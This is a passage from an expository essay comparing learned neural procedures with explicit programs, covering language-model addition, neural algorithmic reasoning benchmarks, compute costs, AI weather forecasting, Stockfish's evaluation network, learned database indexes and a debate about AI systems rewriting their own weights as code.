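
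### How language models add

Claude uses two paths to add 36 and 59, one for rough size and one for the last digit. The last-digit path has something in common with the circles, because last digits form a circle with ten positions. Suppose the rough path narrows the answer to between 88 and 96. Only 95 in that range ends in 5, so the two paths together settle the answer. The range can't be wider than ten, because 85 or 105 might then also fit.

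Two studies of other language models describe the computation differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found what they called a bag of heuristics, in which many neurons each apply a simple rule, such as raising the scores of answers within a certain range or with a certain remainder. The right answer gets the highest score because enough neurons raise it. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that models represent numbers as points on a helix, a line wound round a cylinder, and combine them using something like the clock method.

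The accounts may be compatible. Position along a helix gives a number's rough size, and position round it gives something like the last digit. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 could be responding to position round the helix, and one that favours answers between 90 and 100 could be responding to position along it. But the accounts predict different mistakes. A model that relied on a helix alone should do about equally well on all sums of similar size, while a model with a bag of heuristics should fail on sums that few of its rules cover.

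None of these is the school method of carrying that Claude described. Longer numbers are harder for a model that works like this. The first digit of the answer to 49,999 + 1 depends on the last digits of the numbers being added, so a model that writes its answer from left to right has to work out every carry before it writes anything. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) describes one remedy, which Lee and colleagues published in 2025. They trained a transformer to add short numbers, had it answer slightly longer sums, trained it again on its own answers, and repeated this until it could add numbers of the length they wanted.

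### Training on the steps

In the modular addition experiments, researchers trained the network only on questions and answers. Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning also train a network on the intermediate steps of a known algorithm, hoping it will learn the steps and be able to repeat them on larger problems.

Researchers have different reasons for training a network to imitate an algorithm that already exists. *Primal-Dual Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (He and Vitercik, 2025) explains that a classical algorithm needs its input as clean numbers. A shortest-route program wants one length for each road, whereas a network that had learned to find routes might also use traffic and weather. Mylonas and Spyropoulos's reason is that sorting algorithms are understood well enough to be a good test of whether a network has learned a procedure or something else that gives the same answers.

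The standard benchmark is CLRS-30, which covers 30 algorithms from a well-known textbook and takes its name from the initials of the book's four authors. Each example contains an input, the final output, and hints that record the algorithm's state after every step. For sorting, the hints include the current order of the items and which positions the algorithm is comparing.

The usual model is a graph neural network. It represents a problem as nodes joined by links, such as towns joined by roads, and keeps a list of numbers at every node. In each round, nodes send messages to their neighbours and update their lists. The network uses the same weights at every node and in every round, so it can run on a graph of any size for as many rounds as the algorithm needs.

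Training penalises mistakes in the hints as well as in the final output:

loss = output loss + Σ hint loss at step t, summed over all steps

During training, the network often receives the correct state at the start of each step. In a test it has to continue from its own predictions, so an early mistake can make every later step wrong. This is one reason accuracy falls on larger problems, which usually take more steps. Larger problems can also produce numbers bigger than any in the training data. And the network may have learned a shortcut that works only at the sizes it was trained on, typically up to 16 nodes.

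### One wrong node

The usual score on CLRS-30 is node accuracy, the share of individual nodes with the right label. In a shortest-route problem, each town's label is the town before it on the best route. In *Tackling GNARLy Problems*, Schutz, Darvariu and colleagues (2025) point out that one wrong label can ruin the whole solution, because every route through that town then leads the wrong way. Graph accuracy, the share of graphs with no wrong labels, is stricter.

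If each node is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 64 nodes in a graph are right is

0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53.

Only about half the graphs are fully correct. Node accuracy would have to be about 99.84 per cent for 90 per cent of the graphs to be fully correct.

Errors may not be independent. At 99 per cent node accuracy, a graph of 64 nodes has 0.64 errors on average. If no graph had more than one error, 36 per cent of the graphs would be fully correct. If the errors all fell in the same few graphs and made every node in them wrong, 99 per cent would be fully correct. Researchers therefore need to measure both node accuracy and graph accuracy, because the second can't be calculated exactly from the first.

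Schutz and colleagues compared several models on graphs of 64 nodes, using four algorithms. Breadth-first search visits everything one link away from the start, then everything two links away, and so on. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes, then backs up and tries another. Bellman-Ford finds shortest routes, and Prim's algorithm finds the cheapest set of links that connects every node. These are the percentages of graphs each model got completely right:

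| Algorithm | Standard network | G-ForgetNet | DNAR | GNARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Depth-first search | 24.2 | 15.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Bellman-Ford | 12.4 | 59.0 | not reported | 93.6 |
| Prim | 2.6 | 4.3 | 100.0 | 59.0 |

G-ForgetNet is a 2024 model whose network carries no hidden information from one step to the next. Schutz and colleagues estimated its graph accuracy by raising its published node accuracy to the power of 64, as in the calculation above. On Prim's algorithm, its node accuracy of about 95 per cent seems high, but it gives an estimated graph accuracy of 4.3 per cent.

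GNARL is Schutz and colleagues' own method, and its last two figures, for Bellman-Ford and Prim's algorithm, are somewhat generous. The test stops a run and counts it as correct as soon as it reaches the right answer, if that happens before a step limit, but someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell when to stop.

The choice of measure can even change which model looks better. Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues (2025), in *KNARsack*, trained networks to pack a bag with the most valuable items that fit. The classical algorithm fills in a table, where each entry is the best value obtainable from the first i items with capacity c:

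best(i, c) = the larger of best(i − 1, c) and best(i − 1, c − wᵢ) + vᵢ

Here wᵢ and vᵢ are the weight and value of item i, and the algorithm can take the item only if it fits. It then works backwards through the table to find which items it took. One network learned to fill in the table and another to work backwards, and the researchers compared the pair with a network that chose items directly.

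The direct network scored higher per item, 0.94 compared with 0.79, on problems with 16 items and a capacity of 64, four times the largest capacity in training. But it found the exact solution only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the pair that had learned the steps.

With a version of the table-filling network that handled larger values better, 90 per cent of solutions were exact at 16 items and a capacity of 16. This fell to 51 per cent when both numbers doubled to 32, and to zero at 64, where the score per item was still 0.67. Replacing the second network with exact code raised that score to 0.77 but still produced no exact solutions, so the remaining errors must have been in the table.

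Stoll, Qian and colleagues (2025) built *GraphBench*, a set of tests, partly to measure how well networks learn algorithms. It covers seven graph algorithms at three levels of difficulty, with larger graphs in the tests than in training. They report strong results overall but imperfect extrapolation to larger graphs and to graphs of a different kind.

### Doing better than the algorithm

A network can't improve on the answers of a correct sorting algorithm. But some problems are so hard that practical algorithms only approximate the best answer, and on those a network could do better than the algorithm it learned from.

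In the minimum vertex cover problem, every node has a weight, and the task is to choose a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every link, with the lowest possible total weight. The network built by He and Vitercik imitates a classical approximation algorithm for this problem. The algorithm gives each link a number and gradually raises it. When the numbers on a node's links add up to nearly the node's weight, the node joins the set and those numbers stop rising. The algorithm continues until every link has at least one end in the set. With the settings Schutz and colleagues used as a baseline, the total weight of the algorithm's set is never more than about 2.2 times the minimum.

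The network built by He and Vitercik learned from the steps of this algorithm and from the best solutions for small graphs. In Schutz and colleagues' comparison, it trained on graphs of 16 nodes and was tested on graphs of up to 1,024. On the largest, its sets had a total weight 4.3 per cent lower than the algorithm's. Learning the steps helped it cope with larger graphs, since a version trained on the best solutions alone produced sets that weighed 9.5 per cent more.

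GNARL did slightly better still, with a cost 5.5 per cent lower than the algorithm's, without imitating anything. It used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to higher rewards. Here, an action added a node to the set, and the reward depended on the cost.

The same method did less well on the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of towns. Its tours were 8.6 per cent longer than the best ones with 100 towns, five times the training size, and 45 per cent longer with 1,000. When GNARL was instead trained to imitate optimal tours, its tours of 1,000 towns were 11.8 per cent longer than the best ones, about the same as a classical approximation method from 1976. The success on larger vertex cover problems therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning from reward alone generally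 produces procedures that work at larger sizes.

### Right answers by another route

A network that gets the right answers may still not have learned the algorithm. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) distinguish effectiveness (how often the answers are right) from faithfulness (how closely the network's internal steps match the algorithm's).

They trained graph networks on three of the CLRS-30 algorithms, with and without the intermediate steps, and tested them on larger inputs. The average accuracies were:

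| Algorithm | With steps | Without steps |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8 | 98.7 |
| Bellman-Ford | 86.6 | 90.1 |
| Depth-first search | 11.8 | 16.5 |

The networks did slightly better when trained without the algorithms' steps. Part of the difference may come from other settings, because the results with steps also include some runs with different training penalties. But if the networks had been learning the algorithms from their steps, removing the steps should have made performance much worse.

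Saldyt and Kambhampati also looked inside the networks. Bellman-Ford repeatedly chooses the neighbour that offers the shortest route so far, so a network that follows the algorithm faithfully should attend to that neighbour. The learned attention resembled this only in the early steps, and the networks predicted the algorithm's intermediate states well only near the beginning.

Depth-first search stands out because all the networks scored about 99 per cent at the sizes they had trained on. Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect that gradient descent favours procedures that do many things at once over those in which each step depends on the one before. Breadth-first search can explore many nodes in parallel, while depth-first search must follow one path at a time. To rule out simpler explanations, they gave breadth-first search artificially long sequences of steps, and it still scored 92.9 per cent.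 They also simplified the steps of depth-first search, but it still scored only 11.7 per cent.

CLRS-30 makes depth-first search look somewhat harder than it is, because it accepts only one answer even when several are correct. But another group that accepted any correct answer still got only 3 per cent of the 64-node graphs right. Networks can learn depth-first search, since both DNAR and GNARL got every graph right, so the difficulty seems to lie in ordinary training.

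Networks can represent a great many algorithms, but gradient descent may not find the right weights. Saldyt and Kambhampati calculated weights that made a network carry out Bellman-Ford exactly, and about 500 were enough. More generally, Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* that if a circuit of basic operations can compute a function, a network can compute it to similar accuracy, with a size that depends on the size of the circuit. But in Saldyt and Kambhampati's experiments, further training sometimes moved a network away from exact weights it already had.

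Mylonas and Spyropoulos found that a network took a shortcut when learning insertion sort, the method many people use to sort a hand of cards. Given 5, 8, 3, the algorithm leaves 5 and 8 alone, swaps 3 with 8, and then swaps 3 with 5. They trained the standard CLRS-30 model on lists of 16 numbers. Its errors on the final output fell quickly, but its errors on the hints, which are the algorithm's intermediate steps, barely fell.

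The researchers then took the part of the model that produces the final answer and applied it to the model's state after every step. The output was perfectly sorted for 32 of 64 test lists by step 4 and for 52 by step 10. Real insertion sort didn't finish any of them before step 14.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos call this rushing to the output. They acknowledge that it doesn't show which sorting method the model uses. It is strong evidence against insertion sort, which can't produce the answer so early.

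We have good reason to trust insertion sort on a list of any length, but that reason doesn't carry over to an unknown procedure, even one that reaches the right answer faster. The difference wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to sort 16 numbers. Požgaj and colleagues found that their second network did worse on larger problems when it could see the items' values than when it couldn't. They think it was estimating which items were good instead of following the table.

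### What exact execution required

The networks that did carry out algorithms exactly on larger inputs had a lot of help.

GNARL's network only selects nodes. Hand-written code updates the algorithm's state after each selection, so the network can make a poor selection but can't get the update wrong. Other code prevents selections that would break the rules of the problem. In depth-first search, for example, the network picks two connected nodes and the code records that the search went from one to the other.

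DNAR (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2025) restricts each node to a small set of states and handles ordinary numbers separately. Schutz and colleagues found that this design did not transfer well to problems that need approximation.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos adapted it for insertion sort. In their model, each number sits at a node linked only to its immediate neighbours, so a value can move just one place at a time. Every node has one of six roles, such as "the number being inserted" or "the number to its left". Exact code compares the two numbers in each linked pair. The network has to learn when to swap them and which role each node should have next.

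After every step, the model converts each node's list of numbers back into one of the six roles. This removes small inaccuracies before the next step, so they can't build up as they can in an ordinary network.

After training only on lists of 16, the model sorted every test list correctly at lengths 16, 64 and 128. During sorting, when a number reaches its place, a node that may be far away has to take over as the next number to insert. To help the model make this switch, the researchers added a node that collects information from the whole list, and trained it directly to recognise when an insertion had finished. Without this direct training, the model sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16. It didn't learn to use the information from the whole list, although that information was available and the model still received the correct roles and values at every step of training.

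People supplied the comparisons, the roles, the layout and the signal that an insertion was over. The network had to learn only a small set of rules for moving between roles. Other researchers are trying to find out how much of this help can be removed. Mylonas and Spyropoulos cite 2026 work by Nerem and colleagues that gives conditions under which a carefully trained network recovers Bellman-Ford and can use it on graphs unlike those in its training data.

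Perfect scores at length 128 also don't guarantee perfect scores at every length. The extra node takes a weighted average over all the links in the list. Suppose the link that matters gets 1,000 times the weight of any other. In a list of 16, which has 30 links counting both directions, that link makes up 97 per cent of the average. In a list of 128 it makes up 80 per cent, and in a list of a million only 0.05 per cent. At some length, its contribution could become too small to affect the model's output. Hand-written insertion sort doesn't have this problem, because each of its comparisons involves only two numbers, however long the list is.

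## The cost of learned procedures and of explicit programs

Mylonas and Spyropoulos's model sorts 128 numbers without a mistake, but a few lines of ordinary code do the same, and anyone who needed to sort a list would use the code. Procedures that give the same answers can differ enormously in the resources they use.

### What to compare

The most obvious way to compare procedures is by the number of additions, multiplications and comparisons each needs for one input. It also matters how fast that number grows as inputs get longer, and whether the answer is exact, approximate or only usually right. Writing a program takes a programmer's time, while training a learned procedure takes data and computation. Both also take work to update when their tasks or inputs change.

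Building happens once, so it matters less the more often someone uses the result. If B is the cost of building and r is the cost of one answer, then n answers cost

B + n × r

Training a language model takes about three times as much computation per token as using it. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore has to process about 30 trillion more before using it has taken as much computation as training it.

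A method that needs fewer operations can take longer to run, depending on the hardware. Suppose a chain method needs 1,000 additions, each of which uses the result of the one before, while a parallel method needs 100,000 additions that don't depend on each other. On a processor that does one addition at a time, the chain method finishes 100 times sooner. On a chip with 10,000 adders, the chain method still takes 1,000 rounds because it can use only one adder at a time, but the parallel method takes ten rounds and finishes 100 times sooner. Neural networks consist mostly of operations that can run at the same time, and graphics chips are very good at those.

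### The price of a sum

The network that Nanda and colleagues took apart adds modulo 113 by treating numbers as angles. It reads three tokens (the two numbers and an equals sign), and its running lists are 128 numbers long. Its attention layer computes a key and a value at every position and a query at the equals sign. It then compares the query with the keys to decide how much of each value to bring over. We can count the multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication followed by one addition:

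| Step | Calculation | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| Query at the equals sign | 128 × 128 | 16,384 |
| Keys and values at three positions | 2 × 3 × 128 × 128 | 98,304 |
| Comparing and combining positions | 2 × 3 × 128 | 768 |
| Output of the attention layer | 128 × 128 | 16,384 |
| Into and out of 512 neurons | 2 × 128 × 512 | 131,072 |
| Scores for 113 possible answers | 128 × 113 | 14,464 |
| Total | | 277,376 |

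A processor can do the same job in about three instructions. It adds the two numbers and subtracts 113, and if the result is negative, it keeps the original sum instead. The network does roughly 92,000 multiply-adds for each of those instructions.

The network's strange method accounts for only slightly more than half of this gap, measured in factors of ten. A programmer could write the same five-circle method as ordinary code. If the code looks up sines and cosines in a table, combining two angles takes four multiplications per circle, or 20 in all. Scoring 113 answers on five circles takes another 2 × 5 × 113, or 1,130, for a total of 1,150. That is about 240 times fewer than the network's multiply-adds. The remaining factor of nearly 400 comes from using circles when a processor can add directly.

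Training the network also took a lot of computation. It trained on about 3,830 sums, going through them about 10,000 times. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, training took about 3 × 10¹³ multiply-adds. A processor could use that many instructions to answer all 12,769 possible sums about 800 million times.

Now take a language model with 49 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, each token costs

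2 × 49,000,000,000 = 98,000,000,000 FLOP,

or about 10¹¹. If "36", "+", "59" and "=" are one token each, the model processes four tokens to get to 95, for a total of about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Thirty tokens of written working would add 3 × 10¹². The processor uses one instruction.

The gap in time is smaller than the gap in operations. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations and read 3 × 10¹² bytes from memory each second, and that each weight takes up one byte. The arithmetic for one token then takes 0.1 milliseconds, but fetching the weights takes about 16. An ordinary processor that runs 4 billion instructions a second finishes its addition in a quarter of a nanosecond. The model therefore uses about 100 billion times as many operations for a token as the processor uses for the addition, but takes only about 65 million times as long. Nearly all that time is spent fetching weights, which is why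 companies process many users' requests together and share each read among them.

A model also needs far more computation than a processor to add longer numbers. A 1,000-digit number fills 52 of a processor's 64-bit slots, so adding two of them takes about 52 additions with carries. A model that writes three digits per token needs 334 tokens for the answer, which takes about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP. For both, the computation grows in proportion to the number of digits, but only the model is liable to miss a carry.

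This comparison is a little unfair to the language model, because the processor only adds numbers that somebody has already picked out and put in the right place. The model can read a story about two sisters' ages and work out that it requires addition. Its 49 billion parameters support that ability as well as the addition itself, but it uses all of them even when the question is just "36 + 59 =".

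### Sorting with fewer instructions

A DeepMind result seems to show the opposite. In *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (2020), Li, Gimeno and colleagues trained a network that sorted lists in fewer operations than quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm. Quicksort picks an item, moves smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, then repeats this on each side.

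The network controlled four pointers to places in the list. It received the results of comparing the items at those places with each other and with their neighbours, and chose the next instruction, such as "swap these two" or "move this pointer along". Hand-written code handled the list itself, making the comparisons and carrying out the instructions. The network learned partly by imitating quicksort and partly from a penalty for every instruction it used.

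The learned sorting procedure was trained on lists of 30 to 50 items and sorted every test list correctly, including lists of 10,000. At that length it used 338,948 instructions on average, 8 per cent fewer than quicksort's 368,339.

These figures count the instructions that the network issued and leave out the work of choosing them. The network receives 129 numbers describing the situation and passes them through three layers of 64 neurons. Choosing just the type of instruction, from six types, takes

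129 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 6 = 16,832 multiply-adds,

and choosing which pointers to use takes more. Over 338,948 instructions that comes to at least 5.7 billion multiply-adds, spent to save 29,391 instructions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an instruction can cost more on current processors than carrying it out, and they hope that future processors will include circuits for running such networks.

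The controller is a fixed rule for what to do in each situation, so a programmer who worked out the rule could write it as code and keep the 8 per cent without the network.

The group's network for finding an item in a sorted list used fewer instructions than binary search on short lists, but more on long ones. Binary search, which repeatedly halves the list, needed 6.3 instructions on average for 20 items, and the best learned version needed 4.1. With 1,000 items, binary search needed 21.8 and the learned version 85.8. The learned version always found the right answer, but on lists far longer than those it had trained on, the number of instructions it needed grew in proportion to the length of the list.

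### A network that sorts exactly

Huybrechs went in the opposite direction and turned a sorting program into a network. In *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025), he calculates the weights by hand, without any training. The building block is the larger of two numbers:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y)

The larger of two numbers a and b is b + ReLU(a − b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For 8 and 5 this gives 5 + 3, and for 5 and 8 it gives 8 + 0, both equal to 8. A similar formula gives the smaller number, and four neurons are enough to compute both.

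The connections in a network are fixed, so Huybrechs needed a sorting method that always compares the same positions, whatever the numbers are. He chose bitonic sort, which engineers designed for hardware. For 16,384 numbers it makes 105 rounds of 8,192 comparisons, or 860,160 in total, while quicksort makes about 270,000 on average. But all the comparisons in a round of bitonic sort can happen at once, so a chip with 8,192 comparators would finish in 105 steps. In quicksort, some comparisons depend on the results of earlier ones.

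Sorting the 16,384 numbers this way takes a network with 112 billion parameters, more than many language models have, but only 15.4 million of them (about one in 7,300) are nonzero. An ordinary network would also multiply by the zeros. Huybrechs's code skips them, and it sorted the numbers in 30 milliseconds on a ten-year-old desktop processor. He says this is much slower than quicksort.

Some programs can't be converted exactly into a ReLU network, because the network's output changes continuously with its input. If postage costs £1 up to 100 grams and £2 above that, a program can compute the price with a single if-statement. A ReLU network can only make the price rise steeply near 100 grams, so for some letters it will output a price in between, such as £1.50.

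### Weather forecasts

Sorting and addition have short, exact programs, but nobody has such a program for forecasting next week's weather, even though physicists know the laws that govern air and water.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics model and a learned model side by side. The physics model, IFS, divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. The learned model, AIFS, is a network trained on decades of past weather. When AIFS entered regular service in February 2025, ECMWF (2025) reported that it beat leading physics models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. In July, ECMWF added a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF (2025) says this version runs more than ten times as fast as the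 physics system.

Part of the saving comes from doing less. The physics model works on a grid with points 9 kilometres apart and, as Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, note, 137 levels of height. The learned one has points 31 kilometres apart and 13 levels, so it has about

(31/9)² × (137/13) ≈ 125

times fewer points to calculate. It also moves forward six hours at a time, whereas a physics model has to take steps of a few minutes to keep its calculations stable. Physicists could run their own model on a coarser grid too, but it would forecast less well. The network can skip the detail because it has learned what usually follows from a given pattern.

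AIFS still depends on physics models. Each forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather, which ECMWF makes by combining about 60 million observations with an earlier physics-based forecast. AIFS was also trained on historical records made by fitting a physics model to old observations. The thousandfold saving applies only to running the forecast and doesn't count training or producing the starting estimate.

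This dependence makes the network sensitive to changes elsewhere. In May 2026 ECMWF updated the physics system that produces the starting estimates, and released a new version of the network at the same time. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the physics update increased the old network's errors in surface temperature by up to 20 per cent. The team did not have to work out new equations for the network, but they did have to train it further on a few months of data from the new system, in which winter examples were scarce. A small loss of accuracy remained in the Arctic. The new version also forecasts waves, with errors in wave height about 10 per cent below the physics model's.

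Kocsis and Baran compared ensemble forecasts from the learned model and the physics model at more than 9,000 weather stations and found the physics model substantially better at predicting wind speed near the ground. Statistical corrections to both sets of forecasts removed most of the difference.

The sharpest dispute is over record-breaking weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast predicted records better than AI models did. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang suggests that learned models behave as if they had a ceiling, because their training data contains no examples of weather that extreme.

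Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, think the comparison was flawed. Many learned models are trained to minimise the average squared error. If tomorrow is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, the best forecast by that standard is 39, which is wrong either way and misses the extreme. A single run of a physics model produces one possible outcome, which may well be 42. They argue that the fair test is to compare ensembles, which give a probability for each outcome.

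One study compared two learned ensembles from Google with ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. The physics ensemble missed 39 to 45 per cent of record temperatures, meaning that they were higher than all of its forecasts, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the learned ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share to 9 to 16 per cent, but the learned ensembles still gave better probabilities overall. So a ceiling on forecast values doesn't seem to be a general property of learned forecasts, at least for heat. The study covers one year and one kind of weather, and it didn't test AIFS.

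Physics models keep some advantages in forecasting other extremes. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 studies. Learned models mostly predicted extreme temperatures and the paths of tropical cyclones better, while physics models tended to predict the intensity of events better. Some of the largest and most consistent gains came from combining the two.

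### Judging a chess position

Stockfish, a free program that has long been among the world's strongest chess players, combines hand-written code with a neural network. Its hand-written search tries out sequences of moves and drops those that can't affect the result. Until 2020, hand-written code also scored the position at the end of each sequence by adding up points for features such as material, king safety and pawn structure. Stockfish's developers then introduced a small network to do most of this scoring, and in 2023 they deleted the hand-written version.

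The search judges a huge number of positions for every move, so the network has to be very cheap. Its first layer is large, with over 10 million weights, but its inputs only record which piece stands where in relation to each king. An ordinary move changes one piece's place, so the program can keep the previous result and correct it. The correction takes one subtraction and one addition for each of 512 numbers, or 1,024 operations. The later layers are tiny:

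512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 multiply-adds

The language model from earlier needs about 49 billion multiply-adds for a single token, or nearly 3 million times as many.

Stockfish's neural network was slower than the code it replaced, so the program examined fewer positions per second. It still played better, because the improved judgement of each position outweighed the loss of speed. In the developers' tests, the network added more than 80 Elo points, which corresponds to scoring about 61 per cent against the old version.

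The first network to replace Stockfish's hand-written evaluation learned from the scores the old program had given millions of positions after searching some way ahead. It therefore learned to estimate, without searching, roughly what the old code had needed a search to find.

The search stayed in hand-written code because the rules of chess are short and exact, and a program that occasionally suggested an illegal move or lost track of a line would be useless. Scoring a position doesn't need to be exact, because a slightly wrong score usually leads to the same move.

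### Finding a record in a database

A database index gives the location of a record. The usual kind, a B-tree, is a tree of sorted blocks in which each block points to the next place to look. In 2018 Tim Kraska and colleagues proposed replacing it with a learned model that predicts the location directly.

Binary search finds any number in a sorted list of a million customer numbers in at most 20 steps. If the numbers are spread fairly evenly, a straight line fitted to them might predict each number's position to within 100 places. The program then only has to search 201 places, which takes at most eight steps. It still finds the right position when the prediction is off, because it stores the model's largest error and searches the whole range within that error.

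Kraska and colleagues reported that learned indexes performed lookups up to 70 per cent faster than a well-tuned B-tree and used about a tenth of the memory. Later benchmarks partly confirmed this. In 2020 Ryan Marcus and colleagues found that learned indexes beat traditional ones when the data was in memory and never changed. In 2022 Wongkham and colleagues tested indexes that accept new records. The learned ones did well on data with a simple pattern, but traditional ones were competitive on irregular data and with many insertions.

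Insertions are difficult for a learned index because adding one customer at the start moves every other record up a place, so the model's predictions for those records are all off by one. The same insertion changes only a few blocks in a B-tree. Designers of learned indexes leave gaps for new records and refit parts of the model, which uses up some of the time and memory the index had saved.

### Steel bones

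A processor can add numbers with far less computation than a network, so perhaps a programmer could rewrite everything a network does as fast code. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a 2023 LessWrong post, makes this argument and warns that an AI system able to understand its own weights could rewrite itself as a program, then keep improving that program without computationally intensive training.

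The argument starts from the fact that a network is a mathematical function, so somebody could in principle write down what it computes. In the comments, the author adds that training can find only procedures it can reach by small improvements. Evolution never produced steel bones, although steel is stronger, because no series of small improvements leads from bone to steel. Gradient descent has the same limitation, while a designer can simply choose steel. The author's main example is a modular addition network, which anyone who understood it could replace with three lines of code. The author is least confident in the assumption that code extracted from a network would run efficiently enough, because graphics chips already multiply matrices very fast.

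Seth Herd, who had worked with neural networks for a couple of decades, agreed about arithmetic but thought it a special case because, unlike most thinking, we know exactly how it works and have nothing more to learn about it. He believed that people plan by exploring possible sequences of steps, and he accepted that code could do the exploring. But he thought the exploring works well only because people have excellent hunches about which steps are promising, and he doubted that code could store those hunches more compactly than a network does. He also objected that rewriting a network as code makes it faster but destroys its ability to keep learning, which he considered at least as important.

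He also cited Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, as support. The paradox is that tasks people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess, are easy to program, while things a small child does without effort, such as seeing and walking, are very hard to program.

The author replied that writing poetry might be closed too if we knew exactly how to do it, and asked whether any non-trivial algorithm works better inside a network than as code.

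The addition network supports the author, but it also shows that rewriting a network as code involves two jobs. The first is copying the network's own method into code, which saves a factor of 240. The second is noticing that the network is adding and switching to a better way to add, which everyone already knew. This saves a further factor of nearly 400. Understanding a network that judges faces or chess positions might yield only the first kind of saving, or none.

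Chess and weather forecasting are reasonable examples of learned networks matching or outperforming carefully developed hand-written programs. Programmers spent decades improving hand-written chess evaluation, with every incentive to find something better, and a small network still beat it. Weather forecasters had the laws of physics to start from, and a network now matches or beats their programs on many measures while using a thousandth of the energy. This doesn't prove that no better program exists, since people may not have found it yet. But the case for replacing networks with explicit programs also requires that somebody can find those programs by studying the weights, and neither example provides evidence of that yet.

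Stockfish fits Herd's account of planning almost exactly, because its search is in code and its hunches come from a network. The DeepMind group's work on packing a bag with the most valuable items fits too. Their network chose which combinations to try, and with 640 items it found slightly more value in 20 steps per item than a simple exhaustive search found in 100. Each of its steps required running the network, so it used fewer steps but probably didn't save time. The author would readily accept this kind of mixture, because the post allows some parts of a system to remain networks.

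Stockfish doesn't fit Moravec's paradox as neatly. Herd lists chess as easy for programs, and programs beat the best human players long before they used networks. But part of the game turned out to suit a network better, so a single task can have some parts that suit code and others that suit learning.

Herd's point about continued learning is only partly right. AIFS and most chat models don't learn while people use them, so turning their frozen weights into code would not remove any learning from ordinary use. But developers would lose the ability to adjust the system later by showing it more examples, as ECMWF did after its physics update. They could avoid this by keeping the network, training it further and extracting new code each time, though that would be practical only if the extraction took little work. A procedure also doesn't always need to learn to keep up with new data. A B-tree,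 for example, handles new records more easily than a learned index does.

### Which tasks suit which

Hand-written code is the better choice for a task only if the rule is known and takes little computation to run. The laws of physics govern how air moves, but applying them to every cubic metre of the atmosphere would take too much computation. Physics models therefore have to approximate, as neural networks do, which is why networks can compete with them even though the laws are known.

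| Task | Is there a complete rule that is cheap to run? | Does a small error spoil the answer? | What works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Yes | Yes | Code |
| Sorting | Yes | Yes | Code |
| Searching chess moves | Yes | Yes | Code |
| Judging a chess position | No | Usually not | A network |
| Forecasting the weather | No | No | A network, often with physics |
| Finding a database record | Yes | Yes | Code, or a learned guess that code checks |

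The first column predicts most of the results, and the second usually gives the same prediction. The database is an exception. Its rule requires few resources and its answer has to be exact, but learning can still help because the data has a pattern that a general-purpose rule ignores, and because a guess is quick to check. Whenever checking is quick, a learned procedure can provide speed while a program guarantees that the answer is right.

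A network also needs plenty of examples that resemble the cases it will handle. The learned search did well near the sizes it had trained on and badly far beyond them, and AIFS got worse when its inputs changed. If the cases keep changing and new examples are slow to arrive, an explicit program that is a little worse on average may be the better choice.

The choice between training a network and writing code also depends on how often the task is repeated. Training a network to sort receipts into categories makes sense for a company that processes millions of tax returns, but not for one person's return. The calculations that follow belong in code however many returns there are, because the tax authority publishes the rules and a single wrong digit matters.

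## General systems that write and call programs

A general system can do some parts of a task with what it has learned and use explicit programs for others, including programs it writes itself. Similarly, a person doing her accounts might decide which figures to add up and set up a spreadsheet to calculate the totals.

### Early versions of the idea

In 2012 Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to argue that a really good planner has to be able to write code. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and 20 moves are enough to solve it from any of them. Yudkowsky pointed out that finding such short solutions took several computer scientists 30 years of work on the mathematics and the programs, which they then ran on a cluster of computers. He argued that people had to understand the puzzle's structure and build something that used a better method, because giving the ordinary human planning method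 more computing power would not have been enough.

In Rubik's Cube competitions for the fewest moves, where people have an hour and no computer, the best entrants have solved particular scrambles in 16 moves. But nobody could have checked by hand that 20 moves are enough to solve every scramble.

In the same year, Sotala described a digital mind that designs new modules for itself, each fitted to one kind of problem. He thought that improving the module that designs modules would matter most, because every later module would benefit. To show how much better methods can improve performance, he cited a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

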